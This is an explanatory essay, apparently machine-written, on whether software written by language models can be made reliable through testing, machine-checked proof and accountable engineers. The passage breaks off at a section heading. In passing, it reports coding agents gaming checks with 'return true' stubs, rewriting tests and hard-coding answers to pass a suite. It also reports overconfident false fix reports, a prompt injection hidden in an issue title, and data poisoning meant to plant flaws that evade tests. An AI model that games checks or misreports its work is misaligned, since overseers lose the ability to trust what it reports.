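# Can software written by language models be made reliable by testing, proof and accountable engineers?

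## What is being asked, and how software is checked

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and code and can produce working programs from written instructions. They now write a large part of the world's new software, faster than people can read it. Some engineers think this is acceptable if a team thoroughly checks what the software does and a named engineer is accountable for what ships. Others think reliable software depends on hand construction, in which people write code they understand and can justify step by step, and that checking afterwards cannot replace it.

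The best-known statement of the first position comes from Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught a generation of programmers to write code for other people to read. On 23 July 2026 he posted on X that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", an agent being an LLM that edits files and runs programs on its own. He explained that he would lose the agents' speed if he read their code. Instead he relied on tests, quality metrics and other automatic checks, and had "very high confidence" in whatever passed them. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a programmer who took Martin's side, describes X users splitting that same week into those who insisted on reading every line and those who thought reading code was bad practice.

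The programmer Mark Seemann replied in October with *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026). He writes that his first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread code is correct, but that he quickly put this down to the reflexes of an old programmer. People have always misjudged what code does, including code they wrote themselves. Code review is one of the better ways to catch bugs, but it still misses some. He therefore sets the standard that people often set for self-driving cars, which is to do better than the human system. He sees no inherent barrier to a process without human programmers or reviewers, though he does not claim that any such process has met this standard yet. He worries that some defects will remain, and that when one of them does serious harm, a court will look for a person who signed off on the release.

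By then Martin had loosened the constraints he had built for the agents. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments: September 16*, quotes him as writing that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". He had not moved towards his critics by going back to reading the code. This is a bolder position than the one he took in July, because most of the checks he relied on then are gone and his confidence now has to rest on the agents.

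### How much code models write

Nobody knows what share of all new code comes from language models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of 75% in April 2026, but it covers only Google's own new code, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out.

Independent researchers have to work from public repositories, where many coding tools mark the changes they make, for instance with a line naming the tool as co-author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in leading open-source AI projects in the second quarter of 2026. Amplifying (2026) keeps a daily index of coding agents. For its 1 December snapshot, it sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found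 an agent's mark on 17.8%.

Coding agents are much more common in new projects than in older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 72% to 76% of the projects in its sample that began after August 2025 use them, against 26% to 33% of older ones. By contrast, RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* found an AI marker on fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits (saved changes) to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026.

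These counts are lower bounds, because a programmer who pastes in a model's code under their own name leaves no trace. Google's tools record whether a person or a model produced each byte. Using those records, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, put the model-written share at nearly 70% of submitted code of known origin by the end of March 2026. Google sells AI and has an interest in a high number, but it did measure the share directly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code.

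Human review has not kept up with the growth in code. Among regular contributors to the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median increase in submitted code between early 2024 and mid-2026 was 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on AI-marked pull requests and to 46% on the others. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so this evidence is only suggestive. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, a code verification company. In it, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

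### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an LLM that edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task done. The LLM itself only produces text. A harness carries out the actions, and *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (Majors, 2026) defines it as "the code that wraps the LLM in a loop with tools". Majors, whose background is in keeping live systems running, dates the turning point to the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025. She judges that AI has since written code about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common patterns.

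Suppose the owner of an online shop types an instruction to add a voucher that takes 10% off a basket. The harness sends the model this prompt and a list of the tools it may call. The model replies with a request to open the file that computes prices, and the harness sends back the file's contents. The model then writes an edit and requests a test run. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the model's next input, and the model writes another edit. The cycle continues until the model sends a closing report instead of another request.

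The agent therefore decides when it has finished, and its report can be wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a programmer recalls asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change between two dates had introduced a bug. Codex immediately named a change from after the second date. That was an older model and the mistake was obvious, but people miss less obvious ones. Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev about an assignment in which a coding assistant confidently produced a fix for a security hole that sounded robust but did not work. About 80% of his students lost points because they believed it.

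One remedy is to add a check to the agent's working loop that does not depend on the agent's own account. Willison (2026) recommends test-driven development, an old discipline in which one writes the tests first, confirms that they fail, and then has the agent work on the program until they pass. The tests must fail at first because a test that passes before the feature exists cannot be testing that feature. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, starts earlier, with the specification, a statement of what the program must do. Before writing any code, his agent derives test cases from the specification, including as many edge cases as he can push it to find, and it replays them as it works. It then turns them into a script that queries the finished application without involving an LLM, so that no model can make up the results, though Bouchery concedes that they are only as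 good as the tests.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the agent also wrote the tests. Fowler, in *Recent Changes* (2026), calls automated testing "problematic" for this reason. An agent that misunderstands the voucher rule can write the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test will then pass.

### The kinds of check

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate program. Its most important property is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs it accepts. Engineers can choose from a range of checks, ordered here roughly from quick ones run early to slow ones run late. The shop's voucher is the example for each.

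| Check | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | A tool confirms, without running the program, that each operation receives the right kind of data. | It rejects code that subtracts 10% from a customer's name. |
| Unit test | A short test runs one piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with a known answer. | A €200 basket with the voucher must cost €180. |
| Property-based test | A tool generates many inputs and checks that a stated general property holds on each. | Across 10,000 random baskets, the voucher never raises the price. |
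| Fuzzing | A tool feeds the program large numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash. | Garbled voucher codes pour in until the checkout page falls over. |
| End-to-end check | A person or script runs the whole system as a user would and judges the result. | A script fills a basket, enters the voucher, pays, and compares the charge with the price on screen. |
| Formal proof | A mathematical argument establishes that the program meets a formal specification for every input covered. | No basket and no voucher can bring the total below zero. |
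| Human review | Another person reads the change before it ships. | A colleague notices that the code accepts expired vouchers. |
| Monitoring after release | Tools record how the live system behaves and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. | The average discount doubles overnight and an engineer gets a message. |

The checks differ in what they cover. A unit test covers one input that somebody chose. Property-based testing and fuzzing try thousands of inputs that nobody thought of, but they need a way to decide whether each output is right, called a test oracle. For fuzzing, the usual oracle is whether the program crashed, so a fuzzer will find the voucher code that crashes the page but miss the one that wrongly takes off 11%. A proof covers every input, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. Monitoring covers whatever customers actually do, but it detects failures only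 after customers have encountered them. Majors nonetheless regards production, the live system, as the only real test, because engineers' understanding of the software keeps drifting away from what users encounter.

The checks also differ in whether persuasive wording can change their result. *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, an April 2026 article on Fowler's site, distinguishes computational checks, which an ordinary program runs, from inferential checks, which rely on a model's judgement.

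In the terms of *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), a compiler is computational and an agent that audits another agent's work is inferential. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), a newsletter from a company that sells agent set-ups, similarly distinguishes checks that can stop a release from advisers that can only comment on it. Martin's practice in August fits this distinction. He had stopped reading the code, but he had agents audit finished work and he read their audits. He found that the auditor "often finds things to fix", and warned others to read its answers very carefully, especially the part about what the agent had not done.

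Engineers can also check how well their tests catch bugs. In mutation testing, one of the constraints on Martin's July list, a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as turning "more than €50" into "€50 or more", and then runs the tests. If every test still passes, the tests would have missed that bug. The share of altered programs that pass every test estimates the test suite's false acceptance rate for small artificial errors. It is a poor guide to other kinds of error, such as a requirement that nobody wrote down.

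### What reliability means

Reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. If each checkout in the shop fails independently with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ checkouts all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the probability that ten thousand checkouts all succeed is about 37%.

Under this definition, a program's reliability depends on the conditions of use. Suppose a shop's program gets the price wrong whenever a customer enters two vouchers at once. If the shop issues one voucher a year, perhaps no customer ever triggers the bug and the program is highly reliable, but the same program fails often in a shop that mails out vouchers every week.

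It is incorrect in both shops, because correctness means meeting the specification on every input. A correct program can still leave customers dissatisfied. If the owner forgot to specify that vouchers expire, a program that accepts ten-year-old vouchers meets its specification.

Security is also a separate matter, because attackers look for the rare inputs that ordinary users never type. Goldsmith describes a case from June 2026, in which a change to a public repository of the data company Snowflake removed a step that cleaned the text of incoming issue reports before a script used it. An ordinary title would have done no harm, but five days later a testing agent from the security firm Wiz filed a report with a command hidden in its title and gained read access to Snowflake's internal engineering projects. Finally, maintainability is how easily people or agents can change a program later.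 Bouchery still enforces coding rules on code he does not read, in case someone has to read it one day.

Much of the published evidence on machine-written code, though useful, concerns security holes or clumsy structure rather than how often the code fails.

### The thesis and where it is disputed

The case for shipping code that nobody has read comes down to three claims.

1. Checking outputs can replace trust in how they were made.
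2. The checks can be made strong enough for the use in question.
3. A named person can answer for whatever the checks miss.

The first claim reflects a change in what engineers mean by "verified". Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recommends a guide by Chris Parsons, whose standing advice is to verify every change before it ships. "Verified" used to mean that the programmer had read the change. It now also covers a change that has passed tests, type checks or other automatic gates. How well these checks can replace reading depends on the second claim, and the weaker they turn out to be, the more the named person has to answer for.

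Defenders of writing code by hand object to having models write it at all. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, observes in LeadDev that people come to understand code as they write it, but have to rebuild that understanding during review when a machine writes it. If nobody reviews the code and the system breaks in a way the tests didn't cover, the engineer on call has to work out how the code works from scratch. A defender of the thesis can reply that many programmers never understood their codebases anyway, and that an agent can also diagnose the failure.

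Four questions divide the two sides. How low a failure rate can testing establish, when tests only sample the ways people will use a program? Does a proof about a formal specification still hold for the program as it runs, and does it show that the program does what its users wanted? Does machine-written software fail more often in use than software written by people? And can a person answer for code they have not read in a way that gives any protection to the people who depend on it?

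## The case for generating many candidates and testing them

Engineers who ship code they have not read often think of programming as a search through all possible programs for one that does the job. A language model proposes candidates, a checker rejects the bad ones, and the team ships one that passes. The essay *Vibe Coding Is Dead* likens this process to mining cryptocurrency and summarizes it as "LLM generates, test suite evaluates, selection does the rest." On this view, a program that passes a sufficiently strict check is as good as one that an expert wrote with care.

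The view depends on checking taking less work than writing. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where a puzzle takes a long time to solve but a completed grid is trivial to check. He thinks much software is similar. A team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. In other examples he gives, checking takes as long or longer. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own, and researchers would need years to test a new diet that anyone could propose in a sentence.

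The Instagram example is weaker than it looks, because a program has to produce the right output for inputs that nobody has typed yet, whereas one can inspect all of a completed Sudoku grid. A layperson can see within minutes that photos upload, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages. Advocates of generating and testing should therefore claim only that a team can check a program well enough for its purpose at less cost than writing it by hand to the same standard.

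Wei argues more convincingly that preparation makes checking easier. Reading a program to see whether it is right is tedious, but someone with good tests can check many candidates quickly. The owner of the voucher shop might write down 500 baskets and the right price for each. That could take longer than writing the program, but the owner does it once and reuses the baskets for every later version.

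*Software Engineering is Program Search* goes further, arguing that models can also write tests, build monitoring and suggest ways a design might fail, so checking should come to take far less work, as writing code has. This is partly right, but a model can make the same mistake in a test as in the code, so someone still has to know the correct result. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that checking is becoming the bottleneck as code becomes easier to produce, and that the engineer's job is shifting from writing code to designing the checks.

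### From program synthesis to coding agents

Computer scientists were searching for programs long before language models existed, in a field called program synthesis. In a classic version of the task, a user supplies inputs with their correct outputs, and the computer looks for a program that reproduces them. The number of candidates makes this difficult. If a program is $L$ symbols long and the language has $A$ symbols, a uniformly random guess hits one particular program with probability $A^{-L}$. For 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100, that is one in $10^{200}$. Most researchers therefore kept to small special-purpose languages or short snippets of code.

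*LLM-PV* (2026) describes a method for finding programs that fit labelled examples. According to the paper, the hard part used to be guessing a good program rather than checking it. A model trained on a lot of code guesses familiar algorithms and concise rules instead of random strings. The method shows the model some examples, samples candidate programs from it, runs each in isolation, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on validation data.

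*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea on a very large scale. AlphaCode entered simulated programming contests, in which competitors write programs to solve a problem and the organisers run them against hidden tests. It generated up to millions of candidates per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests supplied with the problem, which could still leave tens of thousands. A second model then generated more inputs, and AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on them and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Over ten contests, AlphaCode's average ranking was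 within the top 54.3%, roughly that of a median competitor.

The coding agents of 2026 need far fewer attempts than AlphaCode did, because each attempt is much more likely to be right. They also revise a failed program instead of starting over. This makes their search more efficient, but they still need a checker to tell when it has succeeded.

### How far to trust an accepted program

How good an accepted program is likely to be depends on both the generator and the checker. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, $s$ the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Among accepted programs, the share that is right is

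$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates for the voucher feature and 300 of them are right, so $p = 0.3$. The checker accepts every right program ($s = 1$) and 5% of the wrong ones ($f = 0.05$). It accepts the 300 right programs and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 90% of the programs it accepts are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are right, the same checker accepts those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the programs it accepts are right.

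The table gives the share for two models and two checkers, along with the average number of candidates the model must write before the checker accepts one.

| Chance a candidate is right ($p$) | False acceptance rate ($f$) | Share of accepted programs that is right | Average candidates per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 17 |
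| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 91 |

The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that an accepted program is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}.$$

The generator determines the first factor and the checker determines the second. Halving the false acceptance rate therefore helps as much as using a model that doubles the odds that a candidate is right. A team that wants 99.9% of its accepted programs to be right needs a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 2,300 if $p$ is 0.3, and about 1 in 100,000 if $p$ is 0.01.

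Low-cost generation gives a model more chances to pass and, less obviously, makes a stricter checker practical. In the last two rows of the table, a stricter checker raises the share of a weak model's accepted programs that are right from 17% to 91%, but the model has to write about five times as many candidates. A model can write 91 versions of a feature so that a very strict checker can reject 90 of them, which a human programmer could not do. It also matters little if the strict checker rejects some good programs. With $p = 0.3$, $f = 0.001$ and half of all right programs wrongly rejected, 99.5% of accepted programs are still right, and the team only has to generate more candidates.

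### What more attempts do not buy

With $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.05$, each attempt has a 0.335 chance of passing. Ten independent attempts produce at least one accepted program with probability $1 - 0.665^{10}$, or about 98%, but the accepted program has only a 90% chance of being right. A thousand attempts would make acceptance almost certain without changing that 90%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) established this limit and measured its effects in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two collections of small programming tasks, each with a basic set of tests and a much larger extended set. They counted a program as accepted if it passed the basic tests, and as correct if it also passed the extended tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned every decimal into a whole number. The basic tests missed this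 because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. Some produced so many that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Stroebl and colleagues also considered a case where a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models they tested this way, even if computing time was free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero.

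Extra attempts can do harm in a real workload because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. The formula's constant share of right programs applies only to a single task. Across a workload, the easy tasks pass early, so those still open after several failures are mostly ones on which the model is usually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It gets 87% of attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, 58% of tasks are easy, and the checker accepts a quarter of wrong programs. On those figures, a program accepted at the first attempt is right about 84% of the time, compared with 58% at the second and 42% at the third.

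The tasks were small and the models are now old. A current model would fail far less often on such exercises, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold in 2026. But any team that resamples against a checker with a fixed false acceptance rate will face the same limit, whatever model it uses.

The natural reply is to strengthen the checker, and Stroebl and colleagues call for the same thing. They found that the false acceptances came mostly from tasks with poor tests. They also exempt proof checkers, which accept no invalid proofs and against which a model can safely try as often as it likes. AlphaCode's history shows how much better tests can do. Li and colleagues inspected programs that had passed the tests in their raw data and found 62% of them wrong. After they had raised the average number of tests per problem from about 12 to 204 and dropped problems that still had too few, the figure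 was 4%. (This is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so it reflects the model as well as the checker.)

Li and colleagues made new tests by slightly altering the inputs of old ones. They kept an altered input only if 30 solutions already known to be correct all gave the same output for it. Most software teams don't have such a set of correct solutions, so a team building new software needs another source of right answers to strengthen its checker.

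Stroebl and colleagues studied independent attempts, but some agents revise their work after reading a failed test. Such an agent learns something about the task, which raises $p$ for its next attempt. It also learns what the test checks, and it may write a program that satisfies only the test, which raises $f$. One company's response to this problem is the best-known example of unread code in practice.

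### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who may use which systems inside an organisation. In July 2025 it set up a three-person AI team. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, described how the team works in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* in February 2026. The team does not allow people to write or review its code. According to StrongDM's *Techniques*, the team treats source code like the internal numbers of a machine-learning model, judging it only by how the software behaves, without reading it.

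The first attempts made little progress without tests. When the team added tests, the agents took shortcuts. A function that consists only of "return true" passes any test that expects "true". An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code so that the code passed. The team therefore now relies mostly on what it calls scenarios instead of tests.

1. People supply a starting point, which StrongDM's *The Principles* calls a seed. It can be a detailed specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program.
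2. Agents write the software and run it.
3. Simulated users work through scenarios, each an end-to-end story of someone using the product. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, as machine-learning researchers hold back data to test a model on material it did not train on.
4. A language model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. The share of runs that would is the "satisfaction" score.
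5. Some of the output goes back to the agents, and the cycle repeats until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing.

In a held-out scenario for the voucher shop, a customer might enter an expired voucher, see it refused, remove two items and pay the full price for the rest. The agent that writes the checkout never sees the scenario, so it cannot write code that handles only that case.

StrongDM's product has to work with other companies' services, such as Slack for messages and Okta for logins. Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and set off their abuse detection, so the team had agents build working imitations of six of them. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that he saw several of these running when he visited the team in October 2025. As he understood it, the team gave an agent a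 service's public documentation, and the agent built the imitation as a self-contained program. The aim was for popular software libraries written for the real service to work unchanged with the imitation. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each imitation with the live service until it stops finding differences.

These imitations are the most convincing part of the scheme. They replace an expensive check with one that the team can run constantly. The team can also test failures it would never risk causing in a live service, and it can still check the imitations against the real service. A few years ago, hardly any company would have paid engineers to rebuild Slack just for testing.

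The satisfaction score is less secure. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the judge is the same kind of model as the author, so the two may share blind spots. The formula depends on how often the judge accepts the mistakes that the agents make. A judge could catch nearly every bug that an engineer planted and still accept the agents' misreadings of the specification, because it reads the specification the same way. The scenarios also lose value if the agents get any feedback from them, because each round reveals a little of what was held out, so the team needs a supply of new ones.

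McCarthy gives neither a satisfaction score nor a count of failures after release, so his account shows that a small team can work this way, but not how reliable the results are. Willison was impressed, and struck that a team would build security software like this, but he had doubts about the price. McCarthy says that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison, whose own subscription costs $200 a month, calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer, and says the approach interests him far less if it really costs that much.

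### A C compiler written by agents

Anthropic spent about the same amount, $20,000, to have a team of agents write a compiler for the programming language C, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini described the experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. He used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, without internet access. Each copy ran in an endless loop in which it claimed a task by writing a small file to mark it as taken, did the work, merged it with the other copies' work and picked another task. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code.

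The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also compiled the database systems SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a functional compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The task was much the same for each model, so a large share of the improvement over a few months came from the models themselves.

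Carlini nevertheless spent most of his effort on the checks. He writes that the checker must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected good compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source projects, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he had to build a stricter system that tested every change against existing code.

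Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini therefore used GCC, the established open-source C compiler, as a reference. His harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down where the fault was. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

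The compiler has known faults. It could not produce code small enough for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still buggy. It builds many projects but not all, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him as finding it more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler.

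Leonardo de Moura is harsher in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He writes that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and will not generalise, and that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. De Moura leads the development of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so he has a stake in the alternative. He overstates his case in one respect, because a collection of memorised answers could not compile the Linux kernel. But the agents worked directly on the kernel and on SQLite until both compiled, so those successes are poor evidence of how the compiler handles programs the agents never saw. Carlini's admission that some projects still fail is better evidence and supports de Moura's view.

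C compilers are also unusually easy to check. People have been writing tests for them for decades, and GCC can supply the right answer for almost any input. The agents' work could be checked this well because other people had already solved the same problem. The result therefore applies best to work where an old program can serve as the reference, such as moving a system from one programming language to another. Lattner expects models to take over much of that work. The result is weaker evidence about new products, which have no such reference.

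Carlini himself came away worried about programmers deploying code they have never personally verified. He used to break into companies' software for a living, to find its weaknesses before criminals did.

### When one programmer leaves code unread

In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard describes a smaller project that has been in production for months, and explains in unusual detail why he rarely reads its code. The program, ShellSyntaxTree, is a parser that breaks command-line commands into their parts. Stannard uses it in Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations. If a command matches a pattern that the user has already approved, Netclaw can run it without asking. A parsing mistake could therefore lead Netclaw to run something the user never agreed to.

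He gives three conditions for leaving the agents alone.

- **The task is narrow.** The parser reports how a command is structured and makes no judgement about whether it is safe. When a command is too complicated to analyse, the parser refuses and warns the program that called it.
- **Checking is cheap.** Stannard collected thousands of commands that AI models had issued through Netclaw, removed private details, and recorded how the parser should read each one. The full set runs in under a minute, and he reruns all of it after every change.
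- **Feedback is fast.** He also runs Netclaw, so he sees misread commands within a day or two of heavy use and adds them to the collection.

Each condition improves a different part of the calculation. A narrow task raises the chance that a candidate is right, and permission to refuse also lowers the false acceptance rate, because a parser can decline to answer when it would otherwise have guessed wrongly. A large collection of examples that runs quickly lets Stannard check every version strictly. Adding each missed command to the collection prevents the same error from passing again, but it doesn't catch errors that nobody has noticed. A wrongly approved command is easier to overlook than an unnecessary request for approval.

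Stannard calls his method verification rather than testing because he tries to be exhaustive. The term is generous, since nobody can list every possible command, as he acknowledges, and a few thousand examples are still a sample. He still sees regressions. He argues more convincingly that his own review would add almost nothing, because he does not know the two command languages well enough to spot subtle errors in a parser for them. For this program, running thousands of real commands is probably a better check than his review.

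He does not recommend the practice for most software. An application for ordinary users stores their data, contains secrets and connects to other systems, and few teams can easily check all of that. He advises other programmers to read most of the code that models write for them.

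## The case for machine-checked proof

Unlike Stannard's thousands of recorded commands, a formal proof covers every input its specification describes, but until recently proofs took too much work for almost everyone. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann and de Moura both argue that language models are changing this. If models can write proofs with little human effort, and a small checker rejects every invalid one, a team no longer has to trust the program's author or read the code.

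In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) compares model-written code that has been proved correct with the machine code that a compiler produces, which programmers don't bother to look at. He would choose a model's program with a proof over "handcrafted code (with all its artisanal bugs)".

### Why a small checker is enough

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people or models write proofs and a small component called the kernel checks them. A finished proof consists of many tiny steps. The kernel confirms that each step follows one of a fixed set of logical rules and that the steps lead to the statement being proved. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. De Moura puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines of code, which experts can audit completely. Other people can also write their own versions in other programming languages and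 see whether the results agree.

Kleppmann therefore thinks that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. Nonsense that a model invents in a legal brief may fool the reader, but a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, and the model has to try again.

A proof checker's false acceptance rate is close to zero, if a program counts as wrong only when it violates its formal specification. This is why Stroebl and colleagues exempted proof checkers from their limit on repeated attempts. A team also doesn't need held-out scenarios like StrongDM's, because a proved statement covers every case. But the team has to lock the specification beforehand, or the agent could weaken it.

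De Moura also argues that someone who tampers with a model's training data could make it insert subtle flaws into the software it writes, designed to evade the tests. His example of a flaw that tests miss is an encryption library whose running time depends slightly on the secret key. Every output is correct, so every test passes, but an attacker who measures the running time can learn something about the key. An attempt to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would fail. He also points out that Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review.

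He wants the checker to come from someone other than the company that sells the model, so that the company isn't checking its own work. He has a stake in Lean himself, but the condition is reasonable and companies can meet it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose results appear below, relied on Rocq and Lean, which neither company controls.

### What proof used to cost

The standard example of how much work proof used to take is seL4, the small core of an operating system. By Kleppmann's figures, it had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, which works out to 23 lines of proof and half a day of an expert's time per line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler,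 are eight times as long as the compiler.

At seL4's rate, an expert would need 100 days to verify a voucher feature of 200 lines, and no shop would pay for that to avoid a few wrong prices. The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in two weeks would take about 230 person-years to verify. Kleppmann says proofs are rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs. Even makers of medical devices and aircraft seldom use formal methods.

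His argument is therefore about the price of proof. If that price falls by a factor of a hundred, many more programs become worth verifying, even if bugs cost no more than before.

### How one proof covers every input

Suppose the voucher shop keeps its valid numbers in a sorted list and wants to look up the number a customer typed. Binary search examines the middle entry, rules out half the list, and repeats with the other half. Here $a$ is the list, $n$ is its length, $t$ is the customer's number, and positions are numbered from zero.

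```
lo = 0
hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2     # rounded down
    if a[mid] < t:
        lo = mid + 1
    else:
        hi = mid
return lo
```

The specification consists of a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which the program must make true. The precondition here is that the list is sorted, so $a[i] \le a[j]$ whenever $i \le j$. The postcondition is that the program returns a position $r$ such that every entry before $r$ is smaller than $t$ and every entry from $r$ onwards is at least $t$. If the customer's number is valid, it is at position $r$. If position $r$ holds another number or is past the end of the list, the shop refuses the voucher.

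For the list 12, 17, 23, 31, 40, 58 and the number 31, the program runs as follows.

| Round | lo | hi | mid | Entry at mid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 31 | hi becomes 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 17 | lo becomes 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 23 | lo becomes 3 |

Both markers are now at 3, the position of 31. But this run tests only one list and one number. There are $2^{320}$ ways to fill a list of just ten 32-bit numbers, so nobody could try them all.

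A proof replaces these runs with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every round. Here the invariant is that $0 \le lo \le hi \le n$, that every entry before position $lo$ is smaller than $t$, and that every entry from position $hi$ onwards is at least $t$. The program has not yet classified the entries in between. The proof has four steps.

1. **The invariant is true at the start.** There are no entries before position 0 and none from position $n$ onwards, so nothing can violate it.
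2. **Each round preserves it.** Since $lo < hi$, the position $mid$ is at least $lo$ and less than $hi$. If $a[mid] < t$, every entry up to and including $mid$ is also smaller than $t$, because the list is sorted. The program can therefore safely move $lo$ to $mid + 1$. Otherwise $a[mid] \ge t$, every later entry is at least $t$ too, and the program can safely move $hi$ to $mid$.
3. **The loop ends.** Each round either raises $lo$ or lowers $hi$, so the whole number $hi - lo$ gets smaller. It can't fall below zero, so there can't be infinitely many rounds.
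4. **The answer is right.** When the loop ends, $lo = hi$. Calling this position $r$ turns the invariant into the postcondition.

The argument never mentions a particular list, so it applies to all of them.

A failed proof can also locate a bug. Suppose a model writes $a[mid] \le t$ instead of $a[mid] < t$. The program still works whenever the customer's number is missing from the list, so it passes a test suite that tries only invalid vouchers. But the proof fails at step 2, because the program can now move $lo$ past an entry equal to $t$, which would make it refuse valid vouchers.

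Some bugs are much harder to find by testing. Many programmers would compute the midpoint as $(lo + hi)/2$, which is mathematically correct. But on a machine whose largest whole number is 2,147,483,647, the sum can exceed that limit once the list has more than about a billion entries. Very few test suites contain a list that long. A verifier that models the machine's arithmetic would still reject the proof unless the precondition limited the list's length.

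### Automated verifiers and proof assistants

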